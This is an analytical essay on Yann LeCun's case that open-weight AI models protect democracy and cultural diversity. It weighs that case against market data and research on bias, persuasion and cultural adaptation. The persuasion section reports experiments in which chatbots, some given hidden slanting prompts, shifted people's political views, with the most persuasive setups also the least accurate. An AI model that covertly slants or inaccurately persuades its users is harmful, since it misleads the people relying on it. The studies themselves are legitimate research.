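# Yann LeCun's case that open AI platforms protect democracy and cultural diversity

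## What LeCun argues and how the argument is built

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist, one of the founders of modern machine learning and a leading advocate of "open" AI, meaning models that anyone may download, run and alter. He defends open models on political as much as technical grounds. He expects AI assistants to soon supply most of what people read and learn on screens. If a few companies own those assistants, they will shape what everyone knows, which he thinks would harm both democracy and cultural diversity. He therefore wants people to build assistants on open models, and he thinks the main obstacle is exaggerated fear of AI and the restrictions it invites.

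LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and joined AT&T Bell Labs a year later, where he developed convolutional networks, a method that came to dominate image recognition. He has taught at New York University since 2003. According to his written statement to the US Senate, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), he joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to create its research laboratory FAIR and became the company's chief AI scientist in 2018. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now disagree with him about AI's dangers. He left Meta in late 2025. The computer-vision conference ECCV (2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at NYU. AMI Labs, his new company, works on "world models", systems that predict how the physical world will respond to an action.

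### Models, weights and what "open" means

LeCun explained at the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) that developers make an AI system in two phases. They first train a foundation model, or base model, on a vast and broad body of material, which few organisations can afford to do. Training means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its material well. Someone then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. This changes the weights and therefore the model's language, knowledge or behaviour. One common result is an AI assistant, a conversational system that finds, selects and words information for its user.

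Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, change it, and keep using it regardless of what its maker later decides. The maker of a proprietary model keeps the weights, so everyone else uses the model on the maker's terms. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), a senator asked LeCun about Llama, Meta's family of language models. He answered that the code was simple and not very innovative, and that the trained weights were the expensive part and the part worth releasing.

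An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Strictly open-source AI also comes with the code, information about the training data, and a licence to study, change and share the whole. LeCun usually calls both "open source". He acknowledged the difference in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* at Davos in 2025, where he said that Meta's models were technically "not really open source", since the licence forbids some uses. Most of his argument still holds for open-weight models, because a group needs only the weights to fine-tune one. But the group also needs information about the training data to know what slant the base model absorbed, and an open-weight release can leave that out.

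### The argument in six steps

LeCun gave the fullest early version of this argument in March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He was responding to a controversy over Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. Critics blamed the pictures on its makers' attempts to correct for bias.

1. AI assistants will mediate every interaction people have with the digital world. Search engines will turn into dialogue systems, and smart glasses will answer questions about the building or the menu in front of the wearer.
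2. No assistant can be unbiased. The obstacle is not mainly technical. People disagree about what counts as bias, so a correction that satisfies one group offends another.
3. Liberal democracies already have an answer to this, a free and diverse press, because they do not want all information to come from one source. LeCun adds that science, too, advances through disagreement.
4. Training a base model is so expensive and difficult that only a few companies can do it properly.
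5. If some of the best base models are open, any group of citizens, any government, charity or company can fine-tune one on its own data. The result will be assistants that differ in language, culture, values and political opinion.
6. People who would keep AI under lock and key for safety's sake are therefore steering toward the worse outcome, in which a few companies control everybody's "information diet". LeCun calls this concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else".

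LeCun's argument mixes forecasts, preferences and inferences. He predicts that assistants will mediate everything and that the "inevitable direction of history" leads to AI built on open platforms. His point about the cost of a base model is an observation about 2024. He prefers many sources over one and wants to keep local languages and values alive, but he assumes his listeners share these values and doesn't try to prove them. He infers that a variety of assistants requires open base models, and that closing them is the greater danger.

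LeCun's conclusion requires the premise that AI assistants will mediate people's access to information. If people keep using libraries, newspapers and each other, a slanted assistant is only one source among many. The conclusion depends less on the claim that an unbiased assistant is impossible than that claim's place in the argument suggests. Even if a company built a perfectly fair assistant, its owner could later change it, so the objection to concentrated control would still stand.

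LeCun's argument depends on training being expensive, because if it were cheap, every community could train its own model from scratch and nobody would have to share. It also requires that fine-tuning can change an assistant's outlook, not just its vocabulary or tone. Finally, openness must be the only way to get variety, which is a stronger claim than that it is a good way. Many competing proprietary assistants might also offer variety, as might models that governments train themselves. LeCun addressed government models in 2026, saying that several countries can build language models that are good but not great, and that people "will just use the best system that's around" (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

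The earlier steps of the argument show that closing models does harm, but not that this harm exceeds what misuse of open models might do. LeCun's last step therefore relies on a separate judgement that catastrophic misuse and loss of control are unlikely. He disagrees with Bengio and Hinton about that judgement.

The comparison with the press is also loose. Newspapers differ because they have separate owners and staffs. Assistants fine-tuned from one base model would be more like newspapers that all edit copy from the same news agency. Fridman also raised a problem familiar from a diverse press, that left and right would each have their own model and society might divide further. LeCun replied that there would be limits, as there are to free speech, with a minimum set of guardrails that "everybody would agree on" and further ones that each community would add. He did not address the point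 about division.

### From the Senate to the United Nations

In his written testimony to senators in September 2023, six months before that interview, LeCun argued for open release on different grounds. He named safety and access as the two defining issues and presented open release as a way to start addressing both, because outside researchers would find flaws in models and small firms would get tools they could not build themselves. He did not mention the press or AI assistants mediating people's access to information.

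LeCun made that part of his case in reply to Senator Jon Ossoff, who said he was not sure what exactly LeCun was proposing and asked whether the law should require openness. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, LeCun said it certainly should not, but that lawmakers should not regulate openness "out of existence" either. He then described a time, perhaps a decade or two off, when an AI system would mediate everyone's dealings with the digital world and hold all human knowledge. Such a system, he said, "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous". It would have to know every language and culture, which would be possible only if a wide population contributed to it, as people contribute to Wikipedia. He also said that open platforms will win as long as regulators do not stop them, which clarifies what he means when he calls their success inevitable.

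LeCun's favourite precedent that day was the internet, which runs largely on open-source software. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside him, accepted the comparison for basic protocols but doubted it for specific, powerful models. He saw merit in developers keeping such models closed and offering access through an interface, where they can set rules for users.

By December 2024, when he spoke at the UN Security Council, LeCun was arguing that foundation models must not only be free and open source but also be trained collaboratively, in data centres around the world. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had described a company such as Meta making the base model and giving it away. He now wanted many countries to help make it, because it had to learn from the cultural material of all of them. He asked governments to collect that material, provide supercomputers in several regions,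 and write rules that would not hinder open models. As evidence of demand, he reported 650 million downloads of Llama and 85,000 open models derived from it. Those figures show that people want a free model they can alter, but they are little evidence of cultural variety, since a derivative may differ from its parent only in size or in some specialised skill.

In March 2024, LeCun was worried about companies on the west coast of the United States. By January 2025, at the World Economic Forum, he had added "or China". That July, at the UN's AI for Good summit, he explained how shared training could work, in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that countries will not hand over their data and that they want AI sovereignty, the ability to run and shape the AI they depend on without another state's or company's permission. Under his proposal, called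 federated training, each region would train on its own data and share only parameter vectors, the lists of numbers that make up a model's weights. LeCun expected this to produce one "consensus model".

LeCun spoke again at UN headquarters in New York on 23 June 2026 (Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). He told the audience that his message was very similar to the one he had brought to the Security Council 18 months before, which "didn't go very far", according to the United Nations transcript. He had earlier predicted that AI would mediate people's access to information, and he now said that people with a question already ask an assistant instead of going to a primary source. He called open platforms "the only way" to sovereignty and diversity. He had failed to persuade Meta's leadership to take an important part in a shared training effort, and after leaving he helped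 start one, Project Tapestry, with the nonprofit AI Alliance. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him.

They had a new reason to that month, because the US government had blocked foreigners from using two of the American company Anthropic's most advanced models. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that LeCun, speaking at a Paris trade fair, compared the block to banning the printing press and said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". The episode supports his case for sovereignty, but in a way the six steps don't include, since a government rather than a company cut off access.

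LeCun has compared AI to the printing press in speeches for years. He credits the press with the Enlightenment and likes to recall its long ban in the Ottoman Empire. This comparison supports wide access to the technology, and it is easy to confuse with his newspaper comparison, which uses the need for a diverse press to argue for many AI assistants. The two arguments are different because a single company could provide wide access without any variety.

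### One standard, many assistants, and whose values

LeCun's Senate testimony fits poorly with the later speeches on three points. The easiest to reconcile is his statement that not every model can or should be open. He told Ossoff he meant that the basic technology should be open, "not the products that are built on top of it". At AI for Good, he still expected two or three proprietary models to survive in niche markets.

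LeCun told the senators that an open model would create an industry standard, and that this was better than dozens of companies building many different models. Within months he was asking for the widest possible diversity. The two positions are compatible if many different assistants are fine-tuned from one common base, which is clearly what he has in mind. He points to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and forecasts one or two dominant open AI platforms of the same kind.

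Unlike Linux, a common base model would carry biases about subjects such as history and religion, because by LeCun's own second step every model takes on the biases of its training data. Fine-tuning would then have to undo whatever slant all the assistants had inherited. His later proposal, a base trained on material from every culture, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because somebody still decides how much of each culture's material goes in and how to merge the results. The layered design reconciles a single standard with real variety only if fine-tuning can change the base model's biases enough, which has to be tested by experiment.

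Layers do not help with the third conflict at all. In the testimony, LeCun wanted the United States to lead so that foundation models "are developed here and represent and share our values". That puts American values in the base, where he later wanted every culture's values. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the French government would never accept three west-coast companies controlling its citizens' digital diet, however well-intentioned they were. It is hard to see why France would object less to American values in a model it can download for free. The most charitable reading is that "our values" meant democratic ones, and he did add "together with other democracies" when speaking to the committee. But a model with democratic values at its core would still not be one that represents all the world's value systems, which is what he described to the Security Council, where China and Russia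 have seats. He was also speaking to the senators as a Meta executive, at a hearing on national security.

Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* pressed LeCun on this point in an interview at AI for Good. The Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn on Llama for its own much-admired model. Thompson asked whether, if LeCun wanted the West to lead, it would be better if China could not study Llama online. LeCun could instead say that it does not matter who is ahead because the whole world will share the technology, but to Thompson, holding both positions seemed contradictory.

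In the Digital Watch transcript, LeCun answered that secrecy would hurt the West more than China. He said that ideas leak anyway after a delay, and that the side that closes its research slows itself down in the meantime. China has excellent engineers and may get ahead in some respects, but he argued that the most important thing is how fast shared ideas become products, and that China is less efficient at this than Silicon Valley. He added that Llama was not purely American either, since 12 of the 13 people who built the first version were in Paris.

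LeCun's reply to Thompson is coherent, because if Silicon Valley gains most from openness, then openness and a Western lead can go together. But he offered no measurement of who gains most, and the claim is hard to reconcile with what he tells the United Nations. Countries that adopt open models to depend less on a few American companies would, on his own account, be joining an arrangement that benefits those companies' home region first.

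## Whether open models would loosen a few companies' control over information

### How far assistants already mediate information

At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026, LeCun repeated his forecast that "before long, virtually all of our information consumption" will pass through AI assistants, according to Maddyness. News consumption is still far from that point. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, based its latest Digital News Report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% of people called AI their main source. Use was higher in the youngest group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). Press Gazette (2026) noted that use was not rising in the UK or the US.

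These figures probably understate how much of people's information comes through AI, because the survey asked about standalone chatbots. Google shows AI-written summaries above its search results, and Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts their US appearance rate at more than 43%. News is also only a small part of what people look up.

A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, so they use chatbots to evaluate the press as well as to get news. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original, so more than half of these users do not regularly look at the source the chatbot summarised.

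LeCun is right that a few companies own the assistants people use. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compiles Similarweb's estimates of web visits to seven large assistants:

| Share of web visits | May 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 79.0% | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 7.6% | 14.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
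| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Grok, Perplexity and Copilot together | 5.7% | 6.3% | 3.4% |

The count leaves out phone apps, the assistant inside Meta's own apps, and big Chinese services such as Doubao. Three American companies have 93% of the visits it covers. OpenAI's share has fallen considerably since 2025, but Google and Anthropic, which also keep their weights private, gained what it lost. DeepSeek, whose maker publishes its weights, has shrunk.

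### Whether a slanted assistant moves opinion

Control over AI assistants matters politically only if a slanted assistant changes what people think. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test of this, with 76,977 British adults, and published it in Science as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale before and after talking, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. In a follow-up to an earlier experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

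The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive setups tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and his co-authors found that ten times more computing in training added only about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. An owner can therefore make an assistant markedly more persuasive with an update that users can't inspect. But the researchers also made a small open-weight model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked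 the best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. The second model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the method still depended on a proprietary system. Even so, neither a citizens' association nor a propagandist needs a frontier model to influence people.

Later studies also found that AI can persuade people. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in Nature, in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding from attitudes to behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, four of them world champions.

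These results show what assistants can do under good conditions, not what they do in ordinary use. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain noted that the British participants were paid and briefed in advance, and that the results may not carry over to other countries. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted that many people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot outside a survey.

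LeCun also worries more about a helpful assistant with a bias than about one that sets out to convert its user. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied something closer to that situation. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning that it might be biased. The versions differed only in hidden text that the researchers added to every message. In one task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, mostly by using the chatbot like a search engine. In the other, they divided a city's spare money among four services, asked the chatbot for feedback and revised their figures.

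Participants moved toward their chatbot's political slant even when it conflicted with their own party's views. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education funding by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised funding for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety funding by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected. On the liberal topics, the neutral version also moved participants from both parties to the left, which fits LeCun's claim that nobody can build an assistant without a slant. However, the sample is small, and the researchers deliberately made the slant strong.

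The assistants on the market lean in different directions. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the official UN languages that each model supports. They then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, how favourable each of its descriptions was. Chinese models answering in Chinese described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists much less favourably than American models answering in English did. Among the American models, Google's Gemini described progressive figures most favourably, and xAI's Grok did the same for nationalist ones.

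Buyl and his co-authors did not identify what causes these differences. They regard the variety as healthy and suggest that regulators prevent monopolies instead of trying to enforce neutrality, which is close to LeCun's position. But their results weaken his claim that open models are the only way to get variety, because Gemini and Grok, both proprietary, were at opposite ends of the American range. Meta's open-weight Llama was closer to Gemini than to Grok.

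### What a release hands over

A newspaper in Dakar that downloads an open-weight model is safe from a supplier that raises its price, changes the model overnight or closes the account. But the newspaper still has to buy chips or rent them from a cloud company. Unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, its model isn't already on readers' phones, and the newspaper lacks millions of past conversations to learn from. It also has no say in whether the model's maker will release the next version, and within a year or so its readers may find the old one inadequate.

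In a 2024 Nature article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model. But they argue that openness alone does little to reduce concentrated power, because a handful of companies control the computing power, the data and the software frameworks that developers build with. Openness can even strengthen those companies, since work that outsiders do on a company's framework is easy to incorporate into its products.

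LeCun described Meta's reasons for open release in very similar terms on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said Meta earns its money from advertising and from businesses that use its services, such as a pizzeria taking orders through WhatsApp. It would have to build a strong model for its own users anyway, so giving the model away costs it little. Outsiders then suggest improvements, and if they build something that Meta's customers want, Meta can buy it. This is a reasonable business plan, but it assumes that Meta will keep its users.

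LeCun's best reply is his comparison with Linux. In the 1990s Sun Microsystems and its rivals sold internet servers that ran their own versions of the Unix operating system on their own chips. Linux, which was free and ran on cheap standard machines, displaced those systems.

Critics usually answer that training a frontier model costs far more than writing ordinary software. Thousands of people wrote Linux in small pieces on their own computers, and a good patch could go straight into the next version. Nobody has built a frontier base model that way. Somebody has to pay for the whole training run in advance, and pay again for the next generation. By the estimates Hackenburg and colleagues used, Grok-3 took about twelve times as much computing to train as the largest version of Llama 3.1, released less than a year earlier.

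Yet cost has not kept open models from competing with closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The evidence on performance favours LeCun, since a three-month lag is small for most purposes and the users he has in mind would hardly notice it. But the funding differs from that of Linux, because companies with large budgets trained these models. Those companies chose to release them and can decide not to release the next ones.

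The comparison is also weak because Linux did win, and a few companies still came to dominate the internet. Google, Amazon and Meta run their services on Linux. Google built Android on it and still has great influence over which apps come installed on a new Android phone. Linux broke Sun's hold on servers without giving anyone outside the dominant companies a hold on search or social media. Open base models could likewise become the standard while most people go on using three or four companies' assistants.

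### Available models and used models

A simple measure from economics shows how much the number of available assistants can differ from the variety people encounter. The effective number of assistants is one divided by the sum of the squares of each assistant's share of use. It is the number of equally popular assistants that would give the same level of concentration.

Suppose three assistants have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. The squares of those shares add up to 0.54, so the effective number of assistants is 1/0.54, or about 1.85. If a hundred open assistants together took 5% of use, drawn proportionally from the three, users would have 103 assistants to choose from, but the effective number would rise only to about 2.05. For it to reach 4, the newcomers would together need about 32% of all use. If they had all inherited one slant from the same base model and were counted as a single source,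 that 32% would raise the effective number only to about 2.8.

The measure rises from about 1.6 in May 2025 to 2.5 in October 2026 when applied to Momentic's figures for web visits. Competition between proprietary companies produced that increase. Similarweb attributes Gemini's gains to Google's ownership of Search, Android and Workspace. This is not the kind of diversity LeCun wants, but the gains did reduce OpenAI's dominance.

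Share of world use doesn't capture some of the benefits of open models. An assistant with 0.1% of world use may be the main one for a small language community. A good free alternative may also restrain the large companies even if few people use it, because their customers could switch to it.

Control of the open-model market shifts quickly, and it has spread as LeCun predicts. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online communities began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the share held by developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to more than half.

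In 2025 concentration began to rise again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 14% of the past year's downloads, and China's share (17.1%) passed that of the United States (15.8%). Organisations that mostly repackage other people's models, for instance by compressing them to run on smaller machines, accounted for more than 22%. Their work makes models easier to use but doesn't widen the range of viewpoints available.

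Longpre and his co-authors call downloads a proxy for use at best. Downloads are an especially weak proxy for testing LeCun's argument because text generators made up only about a fifth of them in 2025, in the sample of popular models that the researchers examined closely. Much of the rest went to image generators and to models that sort or index material, which people don't use to ask about politics. The paper also cites an estimate that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

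Open models are also becoming less open. Models with available training data made up 79% of downloads in 2022 but only about 39% in 2025, when open-weight models overtook strictly open-source ones for the first time. A community that adapts an open-weight model often cannot check what data it was originally trained on.

### When a government or a company changes its mind

In June 2026, an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national-security grounds. This tested the claim that foreigners depend on other people's models. According to Maddyness, LeCun criticised Anthropic, which had earlier limited Mythos to selected companies for safety reasons. He saw "a great deal of arrogance" in the idea that only a few people can be trusted with AI.

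Access returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, and TechCentral.ie reported that LeCun did not expect the ban to have much effect. Still, the ban supports his case in a way that the market figures do not. Users can choose among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but all three are subject to the same government, which could restrict them all with one order. Such an order could not disable weights that a firm in Lyon had already downloaded. This protection is only partial, because Washington could still restrict the chips that the firm needs to run them.

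Meta is the harder case for LeCun, since it was his main example of a company that gives its models away. Llama's licence always had conditions, and because of them the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejected the label for Llama. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need special permission to use the models. For Llama 3.2's image-reading models and for Llama 4, Meta withheld the licence from companies based in the European Union, which weakens the case for Llama as a route to European independence.

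Meta then moved away from open release. In a public letter in July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". LeCun left a few months later. According to TechCentral.ie, he complained that Meta had become too interested in short-term gains and in catching up with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users kept the Llama models they already had, but countries that had counted on a steady supply from Meta found that it depended on one company's strategy. This is the best argument for the shared training effort that LeCun now promotes.

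Chinese companies have filled much of the gap. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that firms choose these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairmen called the trend a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and build up American open models.

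Their report is good evidence that open weights can weaken the hold of American AI companies, even in the United States. It also shows that firms can come to depend on Chinese developers instead. An American firm that builds on Kimi relies on Moonshot for the next version and inherits whatever the base model learned in China, including any censorship that fine-tuning fails to remove.

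## Whether open models preserve languages, cultures and values

LeCun's hopes for cultural diversity depend on how much a community can change a base model after downloading it. So far, communities have had more success adapting models to their languages than to their values. Some adapted models answer fewer questions about local culture correctly than their base models do.

### How a community adapts a base model

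A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a list that its makers fixed before training. If they built the list mainly from English text, an English word is usually a single token, while a word in Hindi or Wolof may break into many. The same sentence then takes more computation to process in Hindi or Wolof than in English, and less of a long document fits into the model at once. A community can add tokens for its own language, but a new token's weights are useless until further training adjusts them.

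That further training, known as continued pretraining, has the model keep predicting the next token, as in its original training, but on local text. This can improve its grammar and add facts, but it can overwrite abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It also takes a great deal of text, which many languages lack. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, quotes a complaint that no translation model could supply the Hindi word for a mushroom called "gein" in Ho, which is not among the 22 official languages that Indian projects usually aim to cover.

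Developers then fine-tune the model on people's preferences. People choose one of several answers to the same question, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like it. The base model limits this stage because a model usually writes the answers people choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. One community might prefer an answer that appeals to religious faith, and another a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious answer, nobody can choose it, and the developers never learn that people wanted it.

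Most tests of regional models measure fluency, translation or reasoning, and a model can do well on all of them while still reflecting foreign assumptions. Some researchers now involve the communities that speak the language in evaluation, as Bhat, Hamna and colleagues did for 11 Indian languages in *Samiksha*.

### LeCun's examples from India and Senegal

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun mentioned a project to adapt Llama 2 to all 22 of India's official languages. He also mentioned Moustapha Cissé, a former colleague who wanted to build an assistant that speaks Senegal's languages, so that people with little access to doctors could get medical information. The assistant was still a goal when LeCun described it. The example also concerns language and accuracy more than values, since good advice about malaria is much the same in Dakar as in Paris.

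Researchers have tested India's models in more detail. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for India with six global ones. Two of the Indian models, Airavata and Gajendra, are adaptations of Llama 2, but they cover only Hindi. One test consisted of 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs, on which guessing would score 25%. For four of the Indian models, the researchers also tested the base:

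| Base model | Indian adaptation | Base model's score | Adaptation's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma (7B) | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 (24B) | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

Only one adapted model scored higher than its base model, and only slightly, so training on Indian text did not reliably add knowledge about India. The questions were in English, which means the scores don't measure how much the models improved at Hindi. The choice of base model mattered far more. Mistral's model, which is over three times the size of Llama 2, scored 24 points higher without any special training for India.

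Agarwal and his co-authors also used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differ. No Indian model was significantly closer to Indian opinion, and three were significantly closer to American opinion. Asked in a survey whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians said "very good" and 17% said "very bad". Sarvam-M assigned "very bad" a probability of 98%.

Many Indians would welcome that answer. It isn't obvious that an assistant should reproduce majority opinion, especially about abolishing elections. LeCun's argument leaves open whether an assistant with a country's values should follow the majority, present the main views, or side with a minority. Still, Sarvam-M's answer did not come from Indians choosing what their assistant should say, and the global model Llama 3.1 gave almost the same answer.

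The problem also appeared when the researchers asked 115 Indians to write about subjects such as their favourite festival and food, and gave most of them autocomplete suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models introduced Westernised or exoticised descriptions. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text written by and for Indians, especially for pretraining.

A small experiment in Project Tapestry, the shared training effort that LeCun advises, tested continued pretraining more directly. In *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, jneums (2026), a contributor to the project's code, describes training two copies of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-4B. One was trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as law, religion and family. The other was trained on Arabic articles about neutral subjects such as weather and engineering, to separate the effect of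 cultural content from that of the language. Both copies then answered questions in Arabic about values, and jneums compared their answers with Egypt's position in an international survey.

Across four samples of articles, the first copy moved an average of 0.051 further toward Egypt than the second, on a scale from about −1 to +1. It moved 0.039 from its own starting point, short of the 0.05 that jneums had set in advance as the threshold for success. The effect disappeared when jneums started from the version of Qwen already fine-tuned as an assistant. An earlier run had produced an effect that looked decisive but disappeared with a fresh set of articles, so a single positive result from such an experiment is weak evidence.

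The AI Alliance's summary of this work on its *Project Tapestry* page is less encouraging. It reports that cultural training changed how a model answered surveys but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. A ministry that tested its national model with a questionnaire could therefore conclude that the training had worked even if users would notice little difference.

### Training from scratch and inherited censorship

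A country can avoid inheriting another developer's choices by training its own base model, as Swiss universities did with Apertus. Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, presented Apertus as an example of national AI development at a planning workshop for Tapestry. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, its emphasis was on responsible data practice and coverage of many languages. AI Singapore also trained the first version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch, but later switched to adapting other developers' open base models, which gave it a much stronger starting point.

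Apertus's makers know what text their model was trained on, while SEA-LION's makers have to accept whatever is in the base model they started from. But training from scratch can't make up for text that nobody has written or digitised. If Agarwal and his co-authors are right about why the Indian models fell short, a new Indian base model trained on the same mix of sources would have the same gaps. It might also be weaker, and LeCun says people will use the best system available.

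Inherited slant is most obvious with Chinese base models, whose descriptions of Hong Kong opposition politicians were unfavourable in the study by Buyl and his co-authors. Whether fine-tuning can remove such a slant depends on how it got there. If developers trained a model to refuse certain questions, others who have the weights can train it to answer them, as the American search company Perplexity did in early 2025 when it modified DeepSeek's R1 and released the result as R1 1776. But if the original training text left out an event or consistently praised one side, a developer has to find the omission or bias and supply new text. These problems are harder to notice than refusals, and a developer may miss a flattering description of an official for years if it is in a language they don't speak.

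### Different models, similar answers

Even if every community had its own model, the models might still give much the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models with 100 requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto or an advertisement. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with identical lists scoring 1. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases in their advertisements for iPhone cases.

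Those figures are less alarming than they sound. Jiang and her co-authors compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. In their tests, between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team measured how similar different people's answers would be.

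The models did give similar answers to one request. Schaeffer and his co-authors asked 15 proprietary and open models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They also found the river in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 open-weight models with nearly the same request. The two sets of models differ in age as well as openness, so this doesn't show that open models give less varied answers, but it gives no reason to think their answers are more varied.

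Models that use similar metaphors can still differ politically. DeepSeek and GPT-4o, for example, can write interchangeable advertisements but describe a Hong Kong activist very differently. A study of values by researchers at Meta, most of them in the laboratory LeCun founded, is more relevant to his argument. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four answers that varied along two scales, one from tradition to secular reasoning and the other from security to self-expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and placed both people and models on these scales.

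People in every country were spread widely across both scales. When the models answered in English, almost all of them, open and proprietary, landed in the secular and self-expressive quarter. The area they covered included only 41% of the people. The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional answers. The comparison is not exact, because people chose among answers written to represent opposite poles while the models could write anything. But this difference can hardly explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

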